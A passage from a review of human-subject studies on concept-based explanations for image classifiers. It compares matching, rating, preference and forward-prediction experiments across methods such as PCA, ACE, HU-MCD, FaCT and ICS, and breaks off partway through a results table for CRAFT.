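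Factorisation was significantly better than PCA with all three classifiers, but significantly better than clustering only with Inception-V3. Clustering beat PCA with both ResNet50 classifiers and did about as well as PCA with Inception-V3.

The scores are somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues picked each test image from the 10% in which the concept was most active, so participants saw clear cases. They also excluded everyone who scored below 20%. If people guessed on all 15 questions, about 40% of them would be excluded and the rest would average about 27%, so the 37.8% for PCA is closer to chance than it looks.

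Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on the ImageNet classifiers. People who saw PCA concepts from ResNet50 were 78% confident on average but only 38% correct. With Inception-V3, the group with the highest accuracy had the lowest confidence. The differences in confidence were not statistically significant for either classifier. Confidence fell along with accuracy only for the bird classifier. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the explanations did not differ significantly between methods for any of the three classifiers, so these self-reports would have revealed little of PCA's problem.

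#### Faithful concepts that people cannot read

PCA was the most faithful method, with factorisation close behind, but people found PCA's concepts the hardest to match. A method was more faithful if the predicted class and its score changed less when the classifier used the rebuilt activations.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason for this. PCA subtracts the average activations, then finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. This rebuilds the activations efficiently with few concepts, but the directions need not correspond to anything visible, and an image can have a negative amount of a concept. Suppose a class has two visible properties, "eyes" and "mouth". PCA may return one direction for "more of both than average" and another for "more eyes and less mouth". A handful of images that score high on the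 second direction will not make its meaning clear. Factorisation uses only positive amounts, so it is more likely to return "eyes" and "mouth" separately.

Factorisation was slightly less faithful than PCA, but its matching accuracy was 23 to 37 percentage points higher. The gap in faithfulness widened as the number of concepts grew, so the loss may be greater for long explanations. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer can avoid this loss by discarding the original final layers and classifying from the rebuilt activations, so that the explanation describes the new classifier exactly. With 30 or more concepts, this reduced classification accuracy by 2% to 5%.

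#### The same method with a very different score

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, adapted the matching task to test their method, HU-MCD. HU-MCD cuts images into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, and allows a concept to span several directions in activation space. They compared it with ACE and with MCD, the earlier method it builds on. Each of the 41 participants matched five images for each of the three methods, which gives 205 answers per method. Participants also marked which concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

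| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognisable and described differently from the others in the question | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

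ACE scored 99% in the intruder test and 43% here. The difference in task probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the two studies also used different people, classes and classifiers. People only have to see that one image doesn't belong to find an intruder, but to match an image they have to tell the concept apart from the others in its class. ACE's separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea could each pass an intruder test and still be hard to tell apart.

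MCD has the same problem. Participants recognised half of its concepts but matched fewer than a third of the images, and they described different concepts in nearly the same words. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to MCD's concepts being too similar. If an explanation lists "dog's head" four times, readers may recognise every concept and still be unable to tell how they differ.

The chance score is harder to determine in this study than in Zhang and colleagues' because participants could choose up to three of the five concepts, or none. If an answer counted as correct whenever the right concept was among the choices, someone who always guessed three would score 60% on average, compared with 20% for guessing one. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than how far their scores are from 20%.

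Grobrügge and colleagues attribute HU-MCD's advantage to the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on outlines that people had drawn or checked. Human annotation therefore contributed to the clarity of the discovered concepts that people recognised best in this study, although nobody labelled the concepts themselves.

### Putting a name to a concept

In a second experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, 30 people chose between four segments of one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They then described the concept in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words made up 77% of the answers.

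For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". All 27 had seen much the same thing, but they might expect different behaviour from the classifier. A photograph of someone from behind should affect a classifier that relies on faces differently from one that relies on people in general. Ghorbani and colleagues did not ask anyone to name hand-labelled concepts, so there is no baseline for judging whether 56% is high or low. A fair comparison would have to hide the labels that normally accompany those concepts.

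Wang and colleagues made a second head-to-head comparison when they tested BotCL. They showed people images with highlighted regions and asked them to choose the phrases that best described what the regions had in common, or "None of them". Some regions came from BotCL's concepts, some from the researchers' own annotations, and some were random scribbles. Twenty people on Mechanical Turk judged each handwritten-digit concept, and 30 judged each bird concept.

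Wang and colleagues used three measures. The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "None of them". Consistency is the share of pairs of participants who gave exactly the same answer. If 15 of 20 people choose one phrase and the other 5 choose another, 115 of the 190 possible pairs agree, and the consistency is 0.61. The third measure, mutual information, is high when people give similar answers for different concepts, so a low value is better.

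| Images | Concepts | Discovery rate | Consistency | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Annotated by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| Digits | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| Digits | Random scribbles | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| Birds | Annotated by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Birds | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Birds | Random scribbles | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

The hand-made concepts did better than BotCL's on every measure. Wang and colleagues describe BotCL's scores as "close to the manual annotation", which is fair for the birds but generous for the digits, where BotCL scored 0.58 for consistency and the hand-made concepts scored 0.84. This gap may be partly due to the digit concepts that stand for a missing stroke. Mutual information is of little use for judging the bird concepts, because even random scribbles scored almost as well as hand annotation.

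The researchers drew the hand-made concepts for this comparison rather than using the CUB attributes. They presumably aimed for clear and separate concepts, so these may be easier to recognise than the labels in an ordinary dataset. The fixed list of phrases probably helped participants in all three conditions. Zhang and colleagues avoided such lists because an unsure participant can pick the closest phrase, which makes a concept appear clearer than it is.

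#### Measuring agreement between free descriptions

To measure how well participants' own descriptions agreed, Zhang and colleagues turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers, using GloVe, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. They then averaged the similarity over all pairs of participants, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. Factorisation scored 0.59, 0.57 and 0.70 for the three classifiers, and PCA scored 0.52, 0.49 and 0.59. The differences were significant only for the birds, although the two methods had differed clearly every time in the matching task.

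These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because descriptions of different parts of the same animal will also be fairly similar. Grobrügge and colleagues used descriptions of different concepts in the same class as the baseline. Descriptions of the same concept were more similar than this baseline by 0.21 for HU-MCD, 0.10 for ACE and only 0.03 for MCD. MCD's score of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that people recognised distinct concepts, because their descriptions of different concepts in a class were almost as similar.

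De Santis and colleagues found that descriptions of LCBM's concepts were up to 0.35 more similar than descriptions of BotCL's. They measured similarity with a language model that represents whole phrases, so their values are not directly comparable with those from GloVe.

### Asking people to rate the concepts

Ratings are quicker to collect than names, so researchers can cover many more concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asked 38 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent a concept was. Its method places a sparse autoencoder inside a classifier designed so that the concepts' contributions add up exactly to each class score. The study covered 100 concepts from an early layer, 100 from a late one and, as a baseline, 60 single channels from a network of the same design without the autoencoder. Participants saw the ten images that most activated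 each concept or channel.

Participants rated FaCT's concepts as far more interpretable than the channels in both layers. This supports using a sparse autoencoder rather than reading individual channels, but the study included no hand-labelled concepts.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested whether highlighting the relevant regions helps. They made two versions of each FaCT concept, one with highlighting and one without, and no participant saw both. Highlighting raised the ratings, by about half a point on average for early-layer concepts. It helped most with simple properties that are easy to overlook in a full photograph. The rating rose by 3 points for a concept that responds to the background and by 2.5 points for one that responds to upward curves.

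The size of the average gain is uncertain. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plotted it for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and only about four people rated each version. Some concepts will have scored low because their raters happened to be strict, and these would tend to score higher with new raters even if highlighting had no effect.

Wittenmayer and colleagues ran the largest of these studies by number of concepts. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five images that most activated a CFM concept, with the relevant regions highlighted, and rated the concept's consistency from 1 to 5. The 908 sampled concepts ranged from rarely active to very common, so they were not just the best examples. Another 92 questions showed images and regions drawn at random from different concepts. Five workers were meant to answer each question.

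The 152 participants who remained after filtering rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least "somewhat consistent". Rarely active concepts were rated slightly more consistent, probably because they are more specific. For example, a concept that responds to one kind of turtle has less varied examples than one that responds to animals.

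The filter removed everyone who had given a random set of images more than 3 points. This excluded careless workers and people who rate everything highly, which made the remaining ratings more credible. But the random questions no longer provide an independent baseline, because the remaining participants cannot have scored them above 3.

In a separate task, 107 participants described the concepts in one or two words. Their descriptions were significantly more similar to the names that CFM had assigned than to names drawn at random from its list. This is a weak test, because even "animal" would be a closer match than a random name for a concept that responds only to dogs' ears. A third task, with 158 participants, tested the links that CFM draws between general and specific concepts, such as "boat" and "sailboat". Participants rated most of 990 linked pairs as mostly or fully related. Wittenmayer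 and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5, rather than participants, to judge which concept in a pair was more general. Its judgements matched CFM's on 300 of the 376 pairs where it found a clear direction.

#### Existing labels as a substitute for participants

Researchers can also test without participants how well discovered concepts match existing human labels. De Santis and colleagues paired LCBM's concepts with the CUB attributes and computed F1 scores, which combine the share of a concept's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. LCBM averaged 0.55 and the better version of BotCL averaged 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match.

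People may recognise a concept even when it matches a dataset's labels poorly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that a dataset of labelled object parts had no labels for several of FaCT's concepts, including "ship mast", "grass" and "helmet". People would recognise these, but a comparison with the labels would count them as failures. They instead propose an automatic score that uses another vision network to measure how similar a concept's highlighted regions are. For late-layer concepts, the score correlated positively with the ratings of each of the 38 volunteers, and strongly (above 0.7) with those of 20.

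### From recognising a concept to understanding the model

A concept that people cannot recognise is of little use to them as an explanation, so it makes sense to run these tests first. They showed that people misread some PCA concepts that looked fine to them, and that some of MCD's concepts were near-duplicates. They give no good evidence that discovered concepts are easier to recognise than hand-labelled ones. In one of the two direct comparisons, scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference. The other favoured the hand-labelled concepts, by a small margin for birds and a larger one for digits. People's accuracy on the same ResNet50 ranged from 38% to 74%, depending on the method used to discover the concepts.

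Recognising a concept does not tell a person how much the classifier relies on it. ACE found both the police logo and the asphalt in photographs of police vans. Asphalt is easy to recognise, but according to ACE's importance scores the classifier relied on the logo and hardly on the asphalt. HU-MCD found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. A participant who correctly writes "hand" still doesn't know whether the classifier would recognise a frog on a leaf. None of the recognition tasks tested this. When Sixt and colleagues asked people which properties a classifier relied on, those shown discovered concepts answered worse than chance.

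Some concepts are easy to recognise because they duplicate the classes, but these explain little. Among the concepts that LCBM learned from a dataset with the classes "horse" and "truck", one consists of horses and another of trucks. People should do well on these in any intruder test. But if the explanation for "truck" is that the image contains the concept "truck", the user has learned nothing about how the classifier recognises trucks.

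The examples also show each concept at its clearest. Participants in the CFM and FaCT studies saw the five or ten images with the highest activations, and those in the ICE study saw images from the top 10%. A classifier also scores less clear images, where a "stripes" concept may respond weakly to fences, shadows or ploughed fields. Someone who has seen only zebras and tigers will name the concept correctly but may be wrong about when it becomes active. Classifiers are also more likely to make mistakes on unclear images, so users need the explanation most for those images.

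## Studies of which explanations people prefer

Someone who recognises two concepts equally well may still find one of them a better explanation. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, asked people to choose between concepts from other people, the language model GPT-4, and ECII, which uses logic to search a class hierarchy. Few preference studies make such a direct comparison.

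### Human-written lists against generated ones

The study used 45 pairs of image sets from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects. Each pair had eight photographs of one kind of scene (group A) and eight of another (group B), such as bakeries and apartment buildings. Participants saw both groups with two lists of seven concepts, and chose the list that better represented what the images in A had and those in B did not. Each person judged 15 pairs and made three choices for each, comparing the human list with ECII's, the human list with GPT-4's, and GPT-4's list with ECII's.

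Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants also answered five extra questions that offered a choice between a human-written list and random words, and the researchers excluded the 35 people who failed more than one of these. The other 265 each made 15 choices per comparison, for a total of 3,975 choices per comparison.

Three people wrote the human lists after looking at the photographs, without seeing the object labels or the names of the scenes. Concepts that all three mentioned went onto the list first, then those that two mentioned, then random picks from the rest. The algorithms worked only from the object labels. GPT-4 received the labels for both groups, with a prompt to list seven general concepts that distinguished A from B. ECII's list consisted of its seven highest-scoring classes.

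People preferred the human lists to ECII's in 83% of their choices and to GPT-4's in 69%. They preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's in 63%.

#### From choices to scores

To place the three kinds of list on one scale, Barua and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. It gives each kind of list a score θ and assumes that the probability of someone choosing i over j is

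P = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), which means that ln[P / (1 − P)] = θᵢ − θⱼ.

Only the differences between scores matter, so the researchers fixed ECII's score at 0.

In total, people chose the human list over ECII's 3,282 times and ECII's over the human list 693 times, which puts the human lists ln(3,282/693) = 1.555 above ECII. By the same calculation, the human lists are ln(2,762/1,213) = 0.823 above GPT-4, and GPT-4 is ln(2,514/1,461) = 0.543 above ECII. If the choices followed the model exactly, the last two differences would add up to the first, but they add up to only 1.366.

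Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, resolves the conflict by finding scores that predict the actual total number of wins for each kind of list, which is 6,044 for the human lists, 3,727 for GPT-4 and 2,154 for ECII. The resulting scores are 1.47, 0.59 and 0.

| Comparison | Choices | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human over ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 82.6% | 81.4% |
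| Human over GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63.2% | 64.4% |

The predictions are only 1.2 points off, so a single scale describes the choices well. On that scale, GPT-4 is closer to ECII than to the human lists.

Barua and colleagues fitted the model to each of the 45 pairs separately and averaged the scores, which gave 1.77 for the human lists and 0.72 for GPT-4. These averages are higher than the scores from the total counts because the total counts mix lopsided pairs with even ones. For example, if people choose the human list 90% of the time for one pair and 50% for another, the scores are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10, but the combined share of 70% gives only 0.85. All three differences between the averages were statistically significant.

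GPT-4's list beat the human one for 8 of the 45 pairs and tied with it for one, but it lost to ECII's list for 12 pairs. The human list lost to ECII's for only one pair, poolrooms and driveways.

#### Why the human lists won

The people who wrote lists had better information than GPT-4. For a set of beauty salons, GPT-4's list included "public transport", which Barua and colleagues trace to object labels such as "streetcar" and "trolley car". Someone who had seen the salons would not have written that. Participants preferred ECII's list for this set to GPT-4's by 66 to 22. The 69% preference for human lists over GPT-4's therefore reflects the information available as well as who wrote the lists.

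The human lists also differ from the usual hand-labelled concepts. People wrote the lists for 16 photographs they had just seen, whereas CUB uses one vocabulary, chosen in advance, for 200 bird species. A preference for tailor-made lists may not extend to a fixed vocabulary.

Another possible reason is that the popular lists often name the scene itself. The human list for bakeries included "bakery", and the one for beauty salons included "salon". When GPT-4 listed "supermarket" and "grocery store" for a set of supermarkets, participants preferred its list to the human one by 59 to 24. ECII's list for the bakeries contained only things in the pictures, such as "bread", "ceiling" and "floor". "Bakery" is a good answer to the question participants were asked, but it doesn't explain how a classifier recognises bakeries. A classifier could well rely on "ceiling", which looks like a poor answer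 but separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

All three lists of concepts described the images, and participants judged only how well the words fitted the pictures. None of the concepts came from inside a neural network or described the weights of the classifier, a simple logistic regression that assigned scenes from the object labels. Barua and colleagues leave it to later work to match such concepts to a network's activations.

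GPT-4 is also an old model, released in 2023, and it received only text in this study. Current models are much stronger and accept images, so the 69% is probably out of date. A repeat of the study could give a current model the photographs that the human authors saw.

The human and ECII lists came from an earlier experiment, *Towards human-compatible XAI* by Widmer and colleagues (2023), which used the same 45 pairs. Barua and colleagues report that its third kind of list was semi-random. People found ECII's lists more meaningful than the semi-random ones, but they preferred the human lists to ECII's 87% of the time. In the later study, new participants comparing the same lists preferred the human ones 83% of the time. The preference for human lists was clear both times, and the change suggests that gaps of a few points between such studies mean little.

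### Studies whose options all came from one source

Jeyakumar and colleagues tested CoDEx, their method for extracting concepts from written explanations, by asking people to choose between four explanations of a video's label. Two came from bottleneck models trained on CoDEx's concepts. Only one of these models used attention, an extra component that scores how much each concept matters to the decision. The third explanation used single words instead of phrases, and the fourth was a random set of two to five frequent concepts.

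Participants chose the full method, with attention, 68% of the time for baseball clips and 57% of the time for clips of everyday life. They chose the version without attention 20% and 28% of the time, and one of the other two options the remaining 12% and 15%.

All four options were lists of concepts that no expert had defined. The study shows that people prefer relevant phrases to single words and random phrases, and that attention helps select the relevant ones. It can't show that people prefer extracted concepts to hand-labelled ones. Adding the baseball expert's list from the labelling-time test as a fifth option would have meant marking those concepts in 2,000 clips, which is the work that CoDEx is meant to avoid.

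*X-CHAR* has the opposite limitation, because people specified all its concepts. The model explains a complex activity in a sensor recording as a sequence of simple ones. For example, hygienic use of a restroom consists of entering, using the toilet, flushing, washing hands and leaving. The explanation also includes a counterfactual, a changed sequence that would be classified differently.

The participants' clear preference for these explanations over ones based on the raw signal is weak evidence for concepts. The paper describes motion-sensor data as unreadable for the average user, so people should prefer almost any explanation in words to a highlighted stretch of signal. Highlighted photographs would be a stronger test, because people can see what is in them. The comparison with an ordinary bottleneck model, which left out the order of events, is more informative, because order matters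 when the question is whether someone washed their hands after using the toilet. Photographs have no such order, so even this result has little bearing on image classifiers.

### Interviews with users of a bird app

The studies described so far paid people to judge systems they did not otherwise use. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) instead interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Participants ranged from people who had barely begun birdwatching to people who worked with birds professionally, and their knowledge of AI varied just as much.

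During an hour-long video call, each participant saw three identifications that Merlin had really made: a correct one, a mistake that people would also make, and a mistake that they would not. Each came with four kinds of explanation:

- a heat map of the regions that mattered,
- similar photographs from the training data,
- a list of concepts in words that counted for or against the species, and
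- prototypes, which matched boxed regions of the photograph to parts of training photographs.

Participants preferred the concepts and prototypes, which they found closest to how people reason about and explain birds, and most useful for their own purposes. One participant doubted that heat maps and similar photographs would change how anyone used the app, asking, "Does it make you take a different photo?"

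The interviews support concept explanations over heat maps, but they do not show which kind of concept people prefer. Participants liked both the text concepts, which resembled hand-labelled attributes, and the prototypes, which resembled discovered concepts in being unnamed image parts. Because the study was qualitative, it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each preference is.

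Moreover, none of the explanations came from Merlin. Kim and colleagues had no access to its models, so they designed the explanations themselves, and they told the participants this. Mock-ups can leave out the wrong labels and near-duplicate concepts that real methods produce, so the participants were enthusiastic about concept explanations at their best.

Their reasons suggest that the better kind of concept depends on the user's goal. Fourteen of the 20 wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds, and seven wanted to know when to trust the app. Learners need concepts they can apply to other birds, and the plain vocabulary of a field guide seems well suited to that. Discovered concepts might also help them, as one participant hoped the app would point out features that people had not thought of. Users deciding whether to trust an identification need to catch errors. One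 participant said they would be more sceptical if an explanation reported a long beak on a bird without one. Users can make that check only if they understand the concept and can look for it in the photograph.

### Recent ratings of automatic methods

Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, let people call two explanations equally good or equally bad instead of making them choose one. They compared three bottleneck models designed to reduce the need for hand labelling: the label-free model, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite. Annotators, mostly students, saw an image, its true class, each model's predicted class, and up to five leading concepts with their contributions. The 300 images showed birds, everyday objects and places. Three annotators judged each of the three pairs of models per image, giving 2,700 judgments on 900 items.

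After the researchers merged the two kinds of tie, all three annotators agreed on only 31.4% of the items and all gave different answers on 12.1%. Random choices among the original four options would have produced unanimous agreement on about 16% of items and three different answers on about 19%. People's preferences between such explanations are partly shared but still vary widely. In 172 of the 900 cases, the majority rated the explanations as tied.

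Karadag and colleagues also tried replacing human judges with five language models that accept images. They had each model score every explanation from 1 to 9, then added up the scores. Where people clearly preferred one explanation, the combined score was higher for the same one 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 83.3% where the human judges were unanimous. The 70.7% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the scale and the way of combining scores that best matched these same human judgments. When they instead showed a single model two explanations side by side, swapping their order changed its answer in 17% to 33% of cases.

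The combined explanation scores rank the models very differently than accuracy does. On images of everyday objects, the most accurate of five bottleneck models, V2C-CBM, got the lowest score for its explanations. A developer who selects a model for accuracy alone could end up with explanations that people dislike.

Neither the people nor the language models could tell whether an explanation was faithful. The prompt for the language models includes a criterion called "concept faithfulness", but judges apply it by deciding whether the weights look plausible, which they can do without knowing anything about the classifier. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings do not prove faithfulness. The human judges also saw which model had classified the image correctly, which may have influenced their choices.

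No model in the study's human comparisons used hand-labelled concepts, although the bird images come from CUB, which includes such labels. The benchmark accepts new submissions, so someone could enter a model trained on the CUB attributes and compare it with the others on the same birds. Language models would still do the scoring, so a new human study would be better.

#### Ratings of discovered and generated concepts

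Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from their method, which uses language models to name the concepts learned by a sparse autoencoder and then filters the names. They compared it with LaBo, in which GPT-3 writes the concepts without access to the images, and with a version of their method without the filtering. Each volunteer saw ten images and rated, from 1 to 5, how visually identifiable the concepts were, how faithfully they described the image, and how clear their causal link to the predicted class was.

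The full method scored best overall, and the differences were statistically significant. This is evidence that concepts drawn from images suit people better than concepts written from general knowledge. Concepts written from general knowledge can fail because they describe things no photograph could show. In one sample question, for example, the prediction "foxglove" was explained by the plant's use in "medicinal teas and tinctures".

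However, LaBo scored higher for food. Gong and colleagues suggest that language models do poorly at describing a processed dish without naming it, whereas GPT-3 can list ingredients and cooking methods. The result is a problem for their case against LaBo, because their example of a concept that no photograph shows was the taste of a dish. People evidently accept some concepts that they must infer from a picture.

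The question about a causal link is more problematic because volunteers could not know what caused the prediction. They could only judge whether the concept seemed a sensible reason for it. The filter raised the ratings, but it can also hide a classifier's reliance on backgrounds and other shortcuts. The study used only images that the model had classified correctly, so it did not test explanations of errors, where people would most need them. It also did not compare the discovered concepts with hand-labelled ones, even though one of its five datasets was CUB, which has hand-labelled attributes.

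In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of their concepts without comparing them to any alternative. Their method has a language model list candidate concepts for each class and keeps those that an image-segmentation model can find in enough photographs. Participants rated concept sets for ten classes on a scale of 1 to 10. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts matched the class.

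These numbers are hard to interpret because the same people did not rate CUB attributes, or a list that a volunteer had written in a minute, for comparison. A high score for matching the class is also expected, because the language model proposed the concepts for that class. Elisha and colleagues did compare methods in a separate task, in which 58 people matched highlighted regions to concepts. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues had found 43% for ACE with a similar task, so even accuracy scores depend heavily on the study, and ratings on a 10-point scale are unlikely to be more stable.

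### When people like what should worry them

People may also approve of an explanation that reveals a flaw in the model. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, told 59 participants that an AI had classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. The AI was simulated. Its explanation for each decision was five other photographs that supposedly activated it in a similar way. Many discovery methods present a concept in the same way.

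The researchers varied four features of these concept images: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. A feature matched the classified photograph in all five images if the AI used it, and in only two or three if it did not. All the photographs came from one railway testing facility, and the background did not affect the danger. An AI that relied on the background might fail on another stretch of track, so participants should have given higher ratings when the background varied.

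The table shows the average ratings of the AI's performance on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all concept images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave the AI more credit for using the three relevant features, especially distance. The small difference for the background went in the wrong direction and was not statistically significant. Most participants had little or no preference about the background, so the small average was not the result of opposing preferences cancelling out. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed a difference of less than five points, 14 preferred the same background, and 5 preferred a varied one.

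When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same. They therefore rated an AI that ignored distance higher for recognising the scenery. A classifier would show this pattern of ignoring distance and recognising scenery if it had learned a shortcut, which is an irrelevant feature used in place of a relevant one.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged whether a feature matters for danger, and ignored it if it does not, without considering whether the AI was using it. The same substitution could affect the other studies in which people rate explanations. Someone who thinks about birds will give high ratings to concepts that describe the bird well, even if the classifier did not rely on them. Such ratings would favour hand-labelled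 concepts, which specialists choose because they matter, and automatic methods that filter out concepts that seem irrelevant. They would count against a method that accurately reported that the classifier relied on the background.

The study is limited because its participants were novices rather than railway staff, the AI and its explanations were not real, and it tested only image explanations. Participants might have objected to a text concept such as "grey shed in the background", which would have stated outright what they had to infer from repetition.

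Better instructions alone may not solve the problem. A training video had already told participants that concept images could be too similar and that this would cast doubt on the AI's ability to handle new images. The repeated background in the experiment was also easy to spot because it was exactly the same each time. With a real classifier, the only sign might be that all the concept images were taken in sunny weather.

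## Experiments on working out what a model does

In forward prediction experiments, people predict a classifier's output, and in bias discovery experiments, they identify which image properties it relies on. Researchers can check both kinds of answer against the classifier itself. Each of the main experiments used only hand-labelled concepts or only discovered ones, so the two kinds of concept can be compared only indirectly.

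### Forward prediction with hand-labelled concepts

*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* introduces SPAM, a classifier that computes the class from concept scores. Unlike an ordinary linear model, it can weight pairs of concepts as well as single ones. For example, if a photograph scores 0.9 for "brown wing" and 0.4 for "cone-shaped beak", SPAM gives the pair the value √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 and multiplies it by a weight. If the pair's weight for "sparrow" is 2, the pair adds 1.2 to the sparrow score, on top of what each concept adds by itself.

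The human study compared SPAM with a linear model and a neural network explained by LIME. All three classifiers used the same predicted CUB attributes as input. LIME, which can explain any classifier, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

Participants first studied eight photographs with explanations, four that the model had classified as bird species A and four as species B. They then saw only the explanations for five new photographs and said which species the model had chosen for each. Each explanation listed the seven terms that contributed most to the model's choice. The researchers recruited 150 people for each condition.

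Participants were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with the linear model and 65% with LIME, compared with 50% for random guessing. SPAM's lead over LIME was clearly significant, but its lead over the linear model was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.038). In a second experiment with SPAM and LIME, participants were most accurate with seven terms for both methods, and longer lists lowered their accuracy.

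The researchers dropped everyone who missed the first of the five questions and averaged the other four, which inflates the scores. Suppose 40% of participants guess and the other 60% are right 80% of the time. Everyone together would average 68%, but half of the guessers and a fifth of the others would miss the first question, and those who remain would average 71%. The filter matters less for comparing the three conditions, because it applied to all of them.

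Hiding the photographs made the answers depend on the explanation alone, as the researchers intended, but it also meant that participants never looked for the concepts in the pictures. Someone who has never seen a bird could notice that "red bill" appears in the lists for species A but not for species B, and could do the same with a made-up word. The 71% is therefore better evidence that the lists contain information about the output than that people understood the concepts. If hand-labelled concepts have an advantage, it would probably appear when people look for the concepts in pictures, which the study did not test.

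#### Predicting when a network will answer "zebra"

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, let participants see the images. TCAV gives a concept one score for a whole class, which is a global explanation. Their method, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), extends TCAV to single images and so also provides local explanations. It starts from an uninformative picture, such as a plain white one, and moves in a straight line from that picture's activations, a′, to the photograph's activations, a. If v is the concept activation vector and h the score for the class, then

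ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × [the average of ∇h · v along the line].

The first factor measures how much further the photograph lies in the concept's direction than the white picture. The second measures how fast the class score rises in that direction. If a photograph lies 2 units further towards "striped" and the zebra score rises by 0.3 per unit on average, "striped" receives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The study recruited 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. For each of 40 images from the internet, they said whether they would call it a zebra themselves and whether they expected the network to do so. Many of the images were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Everyone received basic facts about the network, including its accuracy and three sample predictions. One group received nothing else. A second also saw global scores for six concepts chosen for the study,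 among them "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape". A third saw the global scores and each image's ICS scores.

The table gives the share of correct predictions about the network. An image counts as disputed if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on whether it showed a zebra.

| Group | All images | Network right | Disputed images | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (27 people) | 69% | 66% | 65% | 68% |
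| Global scores (28 people) | 65% | 66% | 58% | 68% |
| Global and local scores (23 people) | 82% | 84% | 72% | 74% |

The total of 69% cannot be the average of the 66%, 65% and 68% in the breakdown, so small differences between the columns deserve little weight. Overall, though, global scores did not improve accuracy and may have lowered it slightly, while adding local scores raised it by 13 points compared with no explanation. Participants who saw local scores also agreed with each other more about what the network would do.

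Global scores are the same for every image, so they give little help with a zebra–donkey cross. ICS, the local score, measures how much each concept raised the zebra score for a particular image. The network did not call the zebra–donkey cross a zebra, and every concept scored about zero for it. A participant who has learned that large scores go with the answer "zebra" can therefore predict the output without thinking about stripes, which could explain the gain from local scores even if participants understood the network no better.

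Some participants wondered whether scores near zero meant that the network had not answered "zebra", and whether the six concepts covered enough. On images the network got wrong, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant. The study included only 11 such images, so it may have missed a real benefit in the cases where users most need one.

### Forward prediction with discovered concepts

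Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on a benchmark by Colin and colleagues. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for seven new images without explanations. They could look back at the training examples. This is a stricter test than the bird and zebra studies because participants see no explanation of the new image that could reveal the answer, so they have to draw a general rule from the explanations they studied.

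The benchmark has three pairs of classes. The first, huskies and wolves, is a standard example of a shortcut, because the classifier can tell them apart by the background. The second is leaves from a palaeobotanical collection, and untrained people do not know what to look for in them. The third, red foxes and kit foxes, tests whether explanations help people understand complicated errors.

Participants saw ACE's concepts, CRAFT's concepts, or CRAFT's concepts with a heat map for each. After screening, each of these groups had 22 to 32 people. The scores for no explanation and for ordinary heat maps appear to come from the benchmark's original participants. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

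| Explanation during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
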